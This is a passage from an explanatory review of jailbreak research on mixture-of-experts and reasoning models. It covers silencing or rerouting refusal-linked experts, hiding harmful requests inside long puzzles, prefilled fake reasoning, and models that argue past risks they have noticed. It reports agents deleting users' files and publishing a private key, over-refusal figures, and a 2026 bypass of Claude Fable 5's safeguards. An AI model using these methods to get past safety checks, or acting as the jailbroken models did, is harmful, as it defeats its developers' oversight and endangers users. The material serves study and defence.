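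In *Large Language Lobotomy*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) studied how eight open models route harmful prompts. For each of 390 harmful prompts, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a harmless twin with almost the same wording. In the detective-novel example, "Who is the murderer in this novel?" might become "Who is the publisher of this novel?" They recorded which experts the router chose for every token and trained a small classifier to identify the harmful prompts from these choices alone. The classifier was right about 93% of the time on prompts left out of its training. The routing of a harmful prompt and its twin differed most at the end, even when the last token was the same, so the router's choices there reflect the meaning of the whole prompt.

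The researchers then ranked the experts by how strongly each one had pushed the classifier towards "harmful". They silenced the top expert, tried the request, and kept silencing more experts until the model gave a harmful answer or wrote nonsense. The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 classified the answers, and people removed any gibberish it had labelled harmful. As a control, the researchers silenced the same number of experts chosen at random.

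| Model | Attack success rate, nothing silenced | Ranked experts silenced | Random experts silenced | Share of all experts silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6% | 86.3% | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11.9% | 83.1% | 34.7% | 47.7% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 14.7% | 81.3% | 24.0% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 11.6% | 76.9% | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 9.4% | 70.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
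| Qwen1.5-MoE | 6.9% | 68.4% | 13.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.9% | 67.2% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.3% | 29.4% | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Average | 7.3% | 70.4% | 16.9% | 19.5% |

The gap between ranked and random experts is good evidence that refusal depends on some experts much more than on others. The 70.4% is inflated, because every added expert gives the attacker another try at the same request. When the researchers silenced the top 20% of experts with a positive score at once, as a fixed group, the average success rate was 27.5%. With the top 40%, it fell to 24.8%, partly because some models' output became incoherent.

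Silencing lowered the models' scores on five tests of language and reasoning by an average of about three percentage points, but some changes were larger. Mixtral lost nearly nine points, and GPT-OSS fell from 82% to 65% on a set of science questions but rose from 56% to 76% on a test of simple inference. These are short-answer tests, so they don't measure whether a silenced model could still write long, accurate instructions.

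The number of experts is also much larger than "a few". In Qwen3, 11.4% is about 700 experts, compared with the 12 in *SAFEx*.

### Steering a request around the experts

Silencing experts requires control of the model itself, so two papers from May 2026 try to change the routing through the input alone.

Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026), in *RouteHijack*, look for the relevant experts in answers instead of prompts. They gave each model a harmful request followed by a ready-made refusal, then the same request followed by a ready-made harmful answer, and counted which experts processed the two answers. For each expert they computed

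Δ = share of refusal tokens using the expert − share of harmful-answer tokens using it

An expert that processes 30% of the tokens in refusals and 5% of those in harmful answers has a Δ of 0.25. To avoid targeting experts that are important for ordinary language, the researchers subtract from Δ the square of the fraction of ordinary tokens that the expert processes. If this expert processes 40% of ordinary tokens, its score falls to 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

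A program then searches for one string of text to add to every harmful request. Such programs normally use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the result, but top-k selection makes this difficult because an expert is either chosen or not. Xu and colleagues instead use the router's probabilities before the selection, which change smoothly. The search favours strings that make the router less likely to choose refusal-linked experts at the last token of the input, and more likely to choose experts linked to harmful answers. It also favours strings that make refusal words unlikely at the start of the answer.

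They tested the string on 313 harmful requests. The table compares the new search with an older one that only tries to make the model begin by agreeing. The last column shows results for a version of the new search that ignored refusal words and relied on routing alone.

| Model | No attack | Older search | RouteHijack | RouteHijack, routing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 19.8% | 78.6% | 89.1% | 40.9% |
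| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4.2% | 21.1% | 87.2% | 47.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.6% | 32.3% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 2.6% | 8.0% | 72.2% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 30.3% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 5.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% | 19.6% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 3.2% | 6.2% | 34.7% | 17.6% |
| Average | 7.1% | 21.9% | 69.3% | 29.1% |

Changing the routing alone helped the attack, but more than half of its success depended on also suppressing refusal words. On Hunyuan, the string made the router slightly more likely to choose refusal-linked experts at the last input token, yet the attack succeeded on 72% of requests. Xu and colleagues suggest that the routing shifted later, once the model had begun to comply. If so, the shift was partly a result of compliance rather than its cause. Each variant they tested left out one part of the search, so none isolates the effect of suppressing refusal words.

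An attacker needs white-box access to an open model to find the string, but can then type it into any related model. On five related models, the string raised the average success rate from 28% to 61%. One of these, a version tuned for programming, already answered 89% of harmful requests without the string. For the other four, the average rose from 12% to 53%. The string succeeded on only 28% of requests against a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering. All five are open models, so these results don't show how well the attack works on a company's hosted service.

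Fei, He and colleagues (2026) did test hosted services in *MISROUTER*. Their search also steers requests away from experts linked to refusal and towards experts that are active in harmful answers. It favours experts that are active on ordinary questions too, to keep the answers coherent. The search first adjusts the routing, then tries to make a harmful answer likely while keeping the routing roughly the same.

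The attack was much less effective against models that differed more from the one used in the search. On AdvBench requests, its average success rate was 43% on that same model, 38% on fine-tuned copies and 4% on hosted services. Fei and colleagues also combined it with FFA, an existing jailbreak in which the user requests a supposedly false but realistic procedure. The table shows the results for the hosted services.

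| Hosted model | Plain request | Misrouter alone | FFA alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral-Large | 6% | 10% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 2% | 8% | 20% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3 | 2% | 2% | 96% | 96% |

The paper reports that combining Misrouter with FFA raised the average success rate from 20.8% to 39.7% across two sets of requests. But the 20.8% is an average over four older attacks, one of which almost never worked on these services. FFA alone averages about 35%, so Misrouter added only about five points. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 requests. If so, a six-point gain would be three more successful requests.

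It is also unclear whether the gains come from routing, because nobody outside the companies can see which experts a hosted model uses. Fei and colleagues describe all six targets as mixture-of-experts models, but Microsoft released Phi-4 as a dense model, which has no router. If the Phi-4 they tested was dense, the gain on it must have another cause.

### Whether safety is stored in these experts

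Disabling an expert can show that a model needs it to refuse requests, but not that the expert contains the information about what to refuse. The expert might detect harmful requests, determine whether the model refuses them, or only pass on a decision that the shared parts of the network have already made.

Silencing more of the ranked experts doesn't always make a model more compliant, although it should if refusal were stored in them. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that a model might give a harmful answer with 10% of its experts silenced, a safe one with 15% and gibberish with 20%. They attribute this to the effect of silencing on later layers. Their classifier also gave about half of all experts a positive safety score, which is hard to reconcile with safety being in a small, separate part of the model.

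The attack's success also depends on how researchers search for the experts. When Xu and colleagues chose experts by comparing prompts instead of answers, their attack's average success rate fell from 69% to 31%. But comparing answers may give a high Δ to an expert that simply specializes in the wording of apologies, because refusals are full of stock apologies and harmful answers tend to be full of instructions. Disabling such an expert could make refusals less likely without affecting the model's judgement of harm.

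*SAFEx* offers some evidence that certain experts help the model recognize harm. The researchers trained linear probes on the outputs of experts that were active on both plain and jailbroken harmful requests. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than probes trained on randomly chosen experts nearby. However, a probe can show that an expert's output contains this information, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

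Changing the routing alone is also a poor way to get harmful answers. When Fei and colleagues compared prompt searches on Qwen1.5, the search that aimed only for the desired routing came closest to it but succeeded on only 36% of AdvBench requests. A search that aimed only for a harmful answer succeeded on 76%, and their full method succeeded on 96%.

A stronger test of whether the suspected experts store the safety behaviour would also force the router to choose them on harmless requests and check whether the model starts to refuse. Arditi and colleagues did something similar with the refusal direction, adding it as well as removing it. They removed refusals from models without experts, so refusal can depend on a small part of a model's activations even when the model has no router.

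*SAFEx* reports that jailbreaks lowered refusals by 48 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, but by only 28 points in Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family. The dense model uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for every token, about ten times as many as the mixture-of-experts model uses, and its training may have differed. The comparison can't separate these differences from the effect of the router, so it doesn't show that mixture-of-experts models are less safe by design.

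### Spreading safety across more experts

If refusal depends too heavily on certain experts, developers could train more experts to refuse. Te Lintelo's team suggests penalizing a model during safety training when it keeps sending the same token to the same experts, or switching experts off at random so that others learn to take over. They haven't tested either idea, and they warn that either could undo the specialization that makes these models efficient.

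Their results suggest that spreading safety behaviour across more experts would help only partly. Mixtral's refusals seem to depend on many experts, since the attack had to silence nearly half of them and damaged the model's other abilities more than in any other case. The attack still succeeded on 83% of requests. Phi-3.5 resisted better, apparently because the same experts handle both refusal and ordinary language, so silencing them produced nonsense. But GateBreaker, an earlier attack that disables individual neurons inside experts, succeeded on 56% of the same requests to Phi-3.5. Using the same experts for refusal and language may therefore stop attacks that silence whole experts but not attacks that target individual neurons.

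Fei and colleagues tested two defences against Misrouter. One gave extra safety training to experts that were rarely active on harmful requests. The other raised the router's scores for experts that were often active on such requests.

| Defence | Success rate on AdvBench | Success rate on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 80% |
| Extra training for weak experts | 30% | 27% |
| Higher scores for strong experts | 44% | 42% |

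They conclude that both defences offer only limited protection, although the extra training cut the attack success rate by about two thirds. They expect this training to be expensive because it has to cover many experts. They also expect the higher scores to make the model less useful by sending ordinary requests to the wrong experts.

A company that runs the model could also watch the router for unusual choices. Xu and colleagues propose an alarm that checks the router's probabilities before the model starts to answer. Their string lowered the probability of choosing refusal-linked experts by an average of 29%, which such an alarm might detect. But the drop was only 7% on Phi-3.5, and the probability rose on Hunyuan, so the alarm would probably miss those attacks.

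Checking the finished answer with a separate model avoids this problem because the check doesn't depend on how the attacker got the answer. The three attack papers from 2026 all relied mainly on Llama-Guard-3 to decide which answers were harmful, so a service that screened its answers with the same classifier would block most of their successful attacks. Like other checks on the server, this check doesn't protect models that attackers run themselves.

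## Long reasoning that weakens refusal

Anyone who can send a message to a reasoning model can give it a long puzzle, whereas few attackers can change a model's router. Before answering, a reasoning model analyses the request step by step in a chain of thought. Special tokens separate the chain of thought from the answer, and all of it becomes part of the input for the answer. A chain of thought can improve the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can also put thousands of tokens between a harmful request and the point where the model should refuse it.

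### Why developers expected reasoning to help

Training a model against known attacks leaves it open to new ones, because nobody can list every attack in advance. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), who worked with OpenAI's models, present reasoning as a more general defence. A model that reasons through a disguised request may recognize what the user wants and apply its safety rules, even if it saw nothing similar in training. In their view, more time to reason helps a model apply clear rules but doesn't fix unclear ones.

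OpenAI had already built a training method, deliberative alignment, on this idea. It teaches a model to recall its written safety rules in the chain of thought and reason about them before answering. The attacks on gaps in safety training gave mixed evidence for the idea, since reasoning helped against ciphers but much less against requests reworded in the past tense.

### Hiding a request behind a puzzle

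In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) first ran a small test of whether longer reasoning weakens refusal. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged much longer reasoning. The last condition changed the prompt as well as the reasoning length, so the added instructions may explain some of the increase.

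The attack needs only black-box access. A second model writes a difficult but harmless puzzle, such as a sudoku or a logic grid, and puts the harmful request in the final step. In the detective-novel example, the target model might have to work out which of five guests slept in which room, then illustrate its solution with the ending of the novel. The second model rewrites the puzzle based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, aiming for longer reasoning and a harmful answer. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) study this use of one model to attack another in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*.

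The table compares the attack with three earlier ones designed for reasoning models, on 100 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded on 100% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, including its own, but the increase from 22% to 94% on Claude is too large to attribute to the judge alone.

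These rates don't show that long reasoning causes the attack to succeed, because the attacker also gets repeated tries and the puzzle disguises the request by turning parts of it into abstract categories. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, with 50 requests at each. The attack succeeded on 36 requests at minimal effort, 38 at low and 34 at high, so more effort made no clear difference. They point out that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the chain of thought. A better control would combine an equally well-disguised request with a puzzle that takes only a few steps to solve.

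Zhao and colleagues reported the weakness to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing it, and several of the companies began evaluating fixes. All the models in the table are now old, so the results don't show how well current models resist the attack.

### Refusal dilution

Zhao's team attributes the attack's success to refusal dilution, in which harmful words have less influence on the next token as harmless reasoning accumulates, until the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. A model's attention weights over the text so far add up to one. If the model spread them evenly, a 50-token request would get 5% of the attention in a 1,000-token text and about 0.1% in a 47,000-token one. Real attention is very uneven, so the researchers had to measure it.

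They studied Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers, and first confirmed that it has a refusal direction like the one in ordinary chat models. Removing that direction from the activations raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

They then measured how far the activation at the last input token pointed along this direction, which they call the refusal component. Each input contained a puzzle, a request and part of a chain of thought about the puzzle. To change only the length, they cut tokens from the middle of a full chain, which gave six lengths from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. The refusal component was close to zero until about layer 15. In later layers, it fell as the chain grew longer, whether the harmful request was plain or inside a role-play jailbreak. It hardly changed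 for harmless requests, so the fall doesn't seem to be a general effect of long inputs. The same trend appeared in gpt-oss-20b over a narrower range of lengths, but was weaker.

For attention, they compared two parts of the original prompt:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful words / attention to the puzzle words

In the experiment, the ratio of attention on the harmful words to attention on the puzzle words fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. The ratio would have stayed the same if the longer chain of thought had reduced attention to both by the same proportion, so the harmful words lost attention relative to the puzzle as well as to the chain of thought. But the drop is only about a sixth, and the measurements cover much shorter chains than the longest ones in the test of the refusal component.

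Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. The researchers selected the heads in layers 15 to 35 whose ratio fell most consistently with length, and disabled them. This lowered the refusal component more than disabling the same number of random heads, and the selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had more effect than those in later layers. The paper's text gives the number of selected heads as 60, but its captions mention disabling six.

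This is good evidence that the selected heads support the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B. It is weaker evidence that hijacking works by drawing attention away from the request, because the researchers measured the signal, not whether the model answered. They could test this more directly by restoring the heads' attention to the request during a successful attack and checking whether the model then refuses. The same explanation may hold for Gemini or Claude, but only the companies that built those models can examine their activations.

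### gpt-oss-20b and the Kaggle contest

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the model could run on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory, and that OpenAI launched a contest the same day to find flaws in the model. The contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter, and a jury from OpenAI and other laboratories would award ten prizes of $50,000 (Turkmenportal, 2025). The Munich Center for Machine Learning reported that more than 600 teams and over 5,900 people took part (*Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge*, MCML, 2025).

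Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), one group of contestants, described five failures in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*. The first, quant fever, is a fixation on numerical targets. The researchers told the model to try to delete 90% of ten files but spare the important ones, of which there were three. It behaved dangerously in 70% of 30 runs, but not when the instruction said "most of the files" instead of "90%". The user in this test has no harmful aim, so quant fever is an accident risk rather than a jailbreak. The researchers tested only gpt-oss-20b, so quant fever may be specific to that model.

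In a reasoning blackhole, the model repeats the same sentences in its chain of thought and never reaches an answer. This happened on 162 of 200 prompts when the model always chose the most probable next token, a setting at which language models in general tend to repeat themselves. Lin, Lu and colleagues suggest that the model has a narrow range of safety reasoning that is too easily triggered, which would depend on how OpenAI trained it. An attacker could use a reasoning blackhole to waste server time, but not to get a harmful answer.

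Schrodinger's compliance occurs when a prompt combines a rule that allows an answer with one that forbids it, making the outcome unpredictable. Harmful requests to gpt-oss-20b succeeded 3.3% of the time as written, 20% after rewording and 44.4% with conflicting rules. This new form of competing objectives probably affects other models too. *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that conflicts weaken large reasoning models more generally.

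The reasoning procedure mirage attack exploits a model's tendency to follow the form of an argument regardless of its content. The attacker takes the model's own reasoning about a harmless request, swaps in words from a similar harmful one, and gives it back to the model as its chain of thought. This succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for an older attack that repeats agreeable phrases in the chain. The older attack succeeded 3.3% of the time in a smaller test in the same paper, so the size of the newer attack's advantage is uncertain.

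Other reasoning models are also vulnerable to harmful content presented as reasoning. *HAUNTATTACK* (2026) put harmful instructions into the conditions of ordinary reasoning problems and succeeded over 70% of the time on average across 11 models. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by Durner, describes a contest entry that added made-up reasoning about policy to the user's message. A classifier trained on the model's activations labelled this text as the model's own reasoning. The finding also held for OpenAI's o4-mini.

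The last failure affects agents and is exploited by chain-oriented prompting, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. gpt-oss-20b refused the final step when the steps came one after another. But when unrelated requests were placed between them, it deleted a user's files in 8 of 10 runs and published a private key in 7 of 10. The weakness is probably general, since spreading a request over several turns also worked on other companies' models.

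Lin, Lu and colleagues also tested gpt-oss on 30 harmful prompts without Harmony, the chat template it is designed for. In the last column, a prompt counts as a success if a search through the model's likely answers found at least one harmful answer.

| Change to the input | Normal random sampling | Search of likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.7% |
| Harmony removed | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Harmony removed and reasoning supplied | 23.3% | 73.3% |

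Removing the template alone led to harmful answers on only two of the 30 prompts under normal sampling. Most of the increase came from also writing part of the model's reasoning for it, a form of prefilling. In Shen and colleagues' earlier tests, deleting the template succeeded on up to 73% of requests to some open models, so gpt-oss-20b seems to depend less on its format than those models do. Only someone who controls the model's raw input can make either change.

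Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago also found gpt-oss-20b impressively robust overall. Their attack repeated an agreeable passage in the chain of thought up to 1,500 times, but more repetitions didn't always raise its success rate. If a long chain were enough to dilute refusal, the rate should have risen more steadily.

General wording tricks also worked on this model. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite, up to four times each, 38 requests that gpt-oss-20b had refused at low reasoning effort. The rewrites succeeded for 15 requests, all through role play or appeals to authority. When the researchers inserted those 15 prompts at different points in an agent's work, success rates ranged from 13% to 87%, so a test of the model alone is a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave.

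### Self-Jailbreak

A reasoning model can also give a harmful answer after its chain of thought has correctly identified the danger. Mao, Zhang and colleagues call this Self-Jailbreak in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026). They divided chains of thought into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing how to respond. In the detective-novel example, a model might note that it must not reveal the ending, suppose that the user is a librarian writing a catalogue, and then decide to answer.

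The researchers gave several open reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks. They used Llama-Guard to identify the harmful answers and a large Qwen model to check whether the reasoning had recognised the risk. Self-Jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In the rest, the reasoning never recognised the risk. These percentages don't measure how often a model gives a harmful answer.

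Across five models, 57% to 59% of the Self-Jailbreak cases were of the "warning" type, in which the model treats a disclaimer as enough to make an answer safe. In another 37% to 41%, the model attributed an innocent motive to the user. The rest involved confused logic. Two human experts largely agreed with the automatic labels.

WildJailbreak prompts already contain excuses and disguises, so the model may get its innocent explanation from the attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a separate study, found similar behaviour when the user did not try to deceive the model, after developers had trained models to reason about harmless mathematics or programming problems. A model might recognize that a request to steal card details is harmful, then assume that the user is testing a shop's security.

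Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give reason to doubt that such arguments usually change the outcome. They found points where a chain of thought switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer, cut the chain before and after each switch, and generated 100 answers from each version. In four open models, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. So a model that notes a danger and then argues past it may have been going to answer from the start.

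Mao's team proposes a training method called Chain-of-Guardrail, which corrects only the faulty part of the reasoning. They collected 15,000 harmful requests and used each model to repair its own chains of thought. One version, Safety Recomposition, keeps the stage that identifies the risk and rewrites the later stages. The other, Safety Backtrack, keeps the whole chain and adds a self-check at the end, but trains the model only on the self-check and the final answer so that it doesn't learn to imitate the faulty reasoning.

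The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. PAIR is an automated attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. SafeKey and STAR-1 are earlier safety-training methods.

| Training | Average attack success rate, five tests | Attack success rate, PAIR | Average score, mathematics, science and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 35.4% | 77.0% |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 10.4% | 75.0% |
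| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 23.2% | 83.6% |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 17.1% | 84.9% |

Chain-of-Guardrail kept nearly all of the model's reasoning ability, unlike the earlier methods. It was less effective than SafeKey against PAIR, and on the smaller Qwen3-8B, SafeKey also had a lower average attack success rate. In Safety Backtrack, training on the whole chain, including the faulty part, raised PAIR's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 27% to 60%.

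The main results for Chain-of-Guardrail don't include how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. All 15,000 training requests were harmful, so part of the safety gain could come from refusing too much. Ri and colleagues measured these wrong refusals for the earlier methods. On Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 cut compliance with a hard set of harmful requests from 87% to 41% but raised wrong refusals from 6% to 46%. SafeKey cut compliance to 56% and raised wrong refusals to 28%. No one has yet run the same test on Chain-of-Guardrail.

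### Whether more reasoning makes a model safer

The best evidence that reasoning protects models comes from Zaremba's experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers had the models reason more, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with clear rules, such as solving a sum while ignoring planted instructions to answer 42, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero. More reasoning also helped against planted instructions on web pages and against 35 known jailbreaks.

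In another test, 40 people tried to jailbreak o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried these at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of 80 prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
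| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning didn't help when an attacking model could reword harmful requests up to 25 times. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to ambiguity, because the attacker often removed so much of the harmful intent that a general answer no longer broke the rules. That may be right, but the clearest gains from reasoning were on tasks least like an ordinary jailbreak, such as arithmetic, and the HarmBench requests in Zhao's study are closer to the rewording test. Zaremba's team also found a prompt that made o1-mini easier to attack by making it reason less, which is the opposite of hijacking.

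Comparisons of models with and without reasoning have given mixed results. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), a multi-turn attack succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful tasks with Kimi K2 and 42 with Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, where it also took far more turns. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, an attack designed for reasoning models, succeeded on every request to Kimi K2 Thinking, so the model's resistance to the older attack did not protect it. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that reasoning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 75.6% to 52.0%, and that of a Pangu model from 99.8% to 75.0%.

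Ri and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in four open models and found that 70% to 97% of requests had the same outcome either way. With reasoning on, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both. Reasoning therefore changed how cautious the models were but didn't make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

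They also found that a linear probe on the first token of the chain of thought could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. To see whether later reasoning changed the outcome, they generated several answers from the same partial chain and computed

variation = 4 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share of answers that refuse. The value is 1 if half of them refuse and 0 if they all agree. After only the first fifth of the chain, the average was already below 0.2, about the value for answers that agree 95% of the time.

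This is hard to reconcile with a refusal that fades slowly over thousands of tokens. But Ri and colleagues didn't test hijacking, in which the long puzzle may delay the point at which the model considers the harmful request. If their probe could predict a hijacked answer from the first token, the disguise would explain the attack better than dilution.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) examined a small Qwen3 model's responses to a set of jailbreaks and found that safety reasoning made up 27.9% of the chain of thought when the model refused and 15.7% when the jailbreak succeeded. More complex attacks also reduced this share. The figures show only a correlation, but they fit both sets of results, since extra reasoning can help when it is about the rules but not when it is about a sudoku. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that training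 matters too, because extra reasoning added more protection to models that were already robust.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently lowered robustness.

Safety reminders are simple to add to the chain of thought, but they bring the usual increase in wrong refusals. In Ri's results for Olmo-3-7B-Think, a short reminder at the start cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% but raised wrong refusals from 21% to 49%. Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring the refusal signal during reasoning, or training models to keep attending to harmful words however long the chain becomes, but they haven't tested either. A safety classifier that reads only the final answer would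 avoid dilution, because its input wouldn't include the puzzle or the chain of thought.

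## The Claude Fable 5 bypass and its repair

Safety classifiers stopped several of the attacks described so far, but they have trouble with requests that an attacker and an honest user would both make. In June 2026, a jailbreak involving this kind of request led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models three days after their release.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. In the month before the release, it doubled the number of researchers and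 engineers working on these safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organizations and the company's own teams had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate these jailbreaks.

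Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June it sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

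The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the directive escalates the American use of export controls on advanced AI. It advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to find out who their users are and where they come from.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July.

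### The dispute over the directive

The government has said little publicly about its reasons. Anthropic said the directive cited national security but gave no details. Fortune reported that officials feared someone could get around the models' safeguards. After two weeks of talks, Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to keep the country's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

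Anthropic describes Fable 5 as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so if the safeguards fail, anyone with an account might be able to use the abilities that Anthropic reserved for a few partners. An official who hears of a bypass three days after the release can't immediately tell how much it unlocks. If it unlocked everything, leaving the model online during the investigation could do serious damage.

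Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known and ones other public models could also find. It argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry has a narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop all companies from releasing new models. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

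Its claim about the industry is well supported, since researchers have found some way to bypass the safeguards of nearly every model they have studied closely. But the argument also depends on the Amazon bypass being narrow, and outsiders have little evidence about whether it was.

### What is known about the bypass

Most of the public information comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back online. It describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Its posts leave out the prompt, the names of the vulnerabilities and how often the method worked.

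Anthropic tested whether weaker models could achieve the same results as Fable 5. Several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit demonstration could also produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much cheaper model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5.

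This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the method, because a prompt that gets a model to find easy vulnerabilities might also get it to find hard ones. Checking this would require trying the method on code whose flaws only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic doesn't describe such a test.

The exploit code is also hard to classify. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions only identifying vulnerabilities, while its post of 30 June also mentions the exploit and describes the whole episode as routine defensive work. But in a July post about Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic puts exploit development in a category that it intends to block. Very simple demonstrations might reasonably count as defensive, since programmers use them to confirm that a flaw is real. But if Anthropic's own documents leave doubt about one piece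 of code, a classifier will often have trouble with such cases too.

### Drawing a line through dual-use requests

A dual-use request is one that could serve either a defender or an attacker. Someone who asks a model to find weak points in a program may want to repair them or break in through them. Anthropic's July post divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response from Fable 5's classifiers |
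|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
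| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow |

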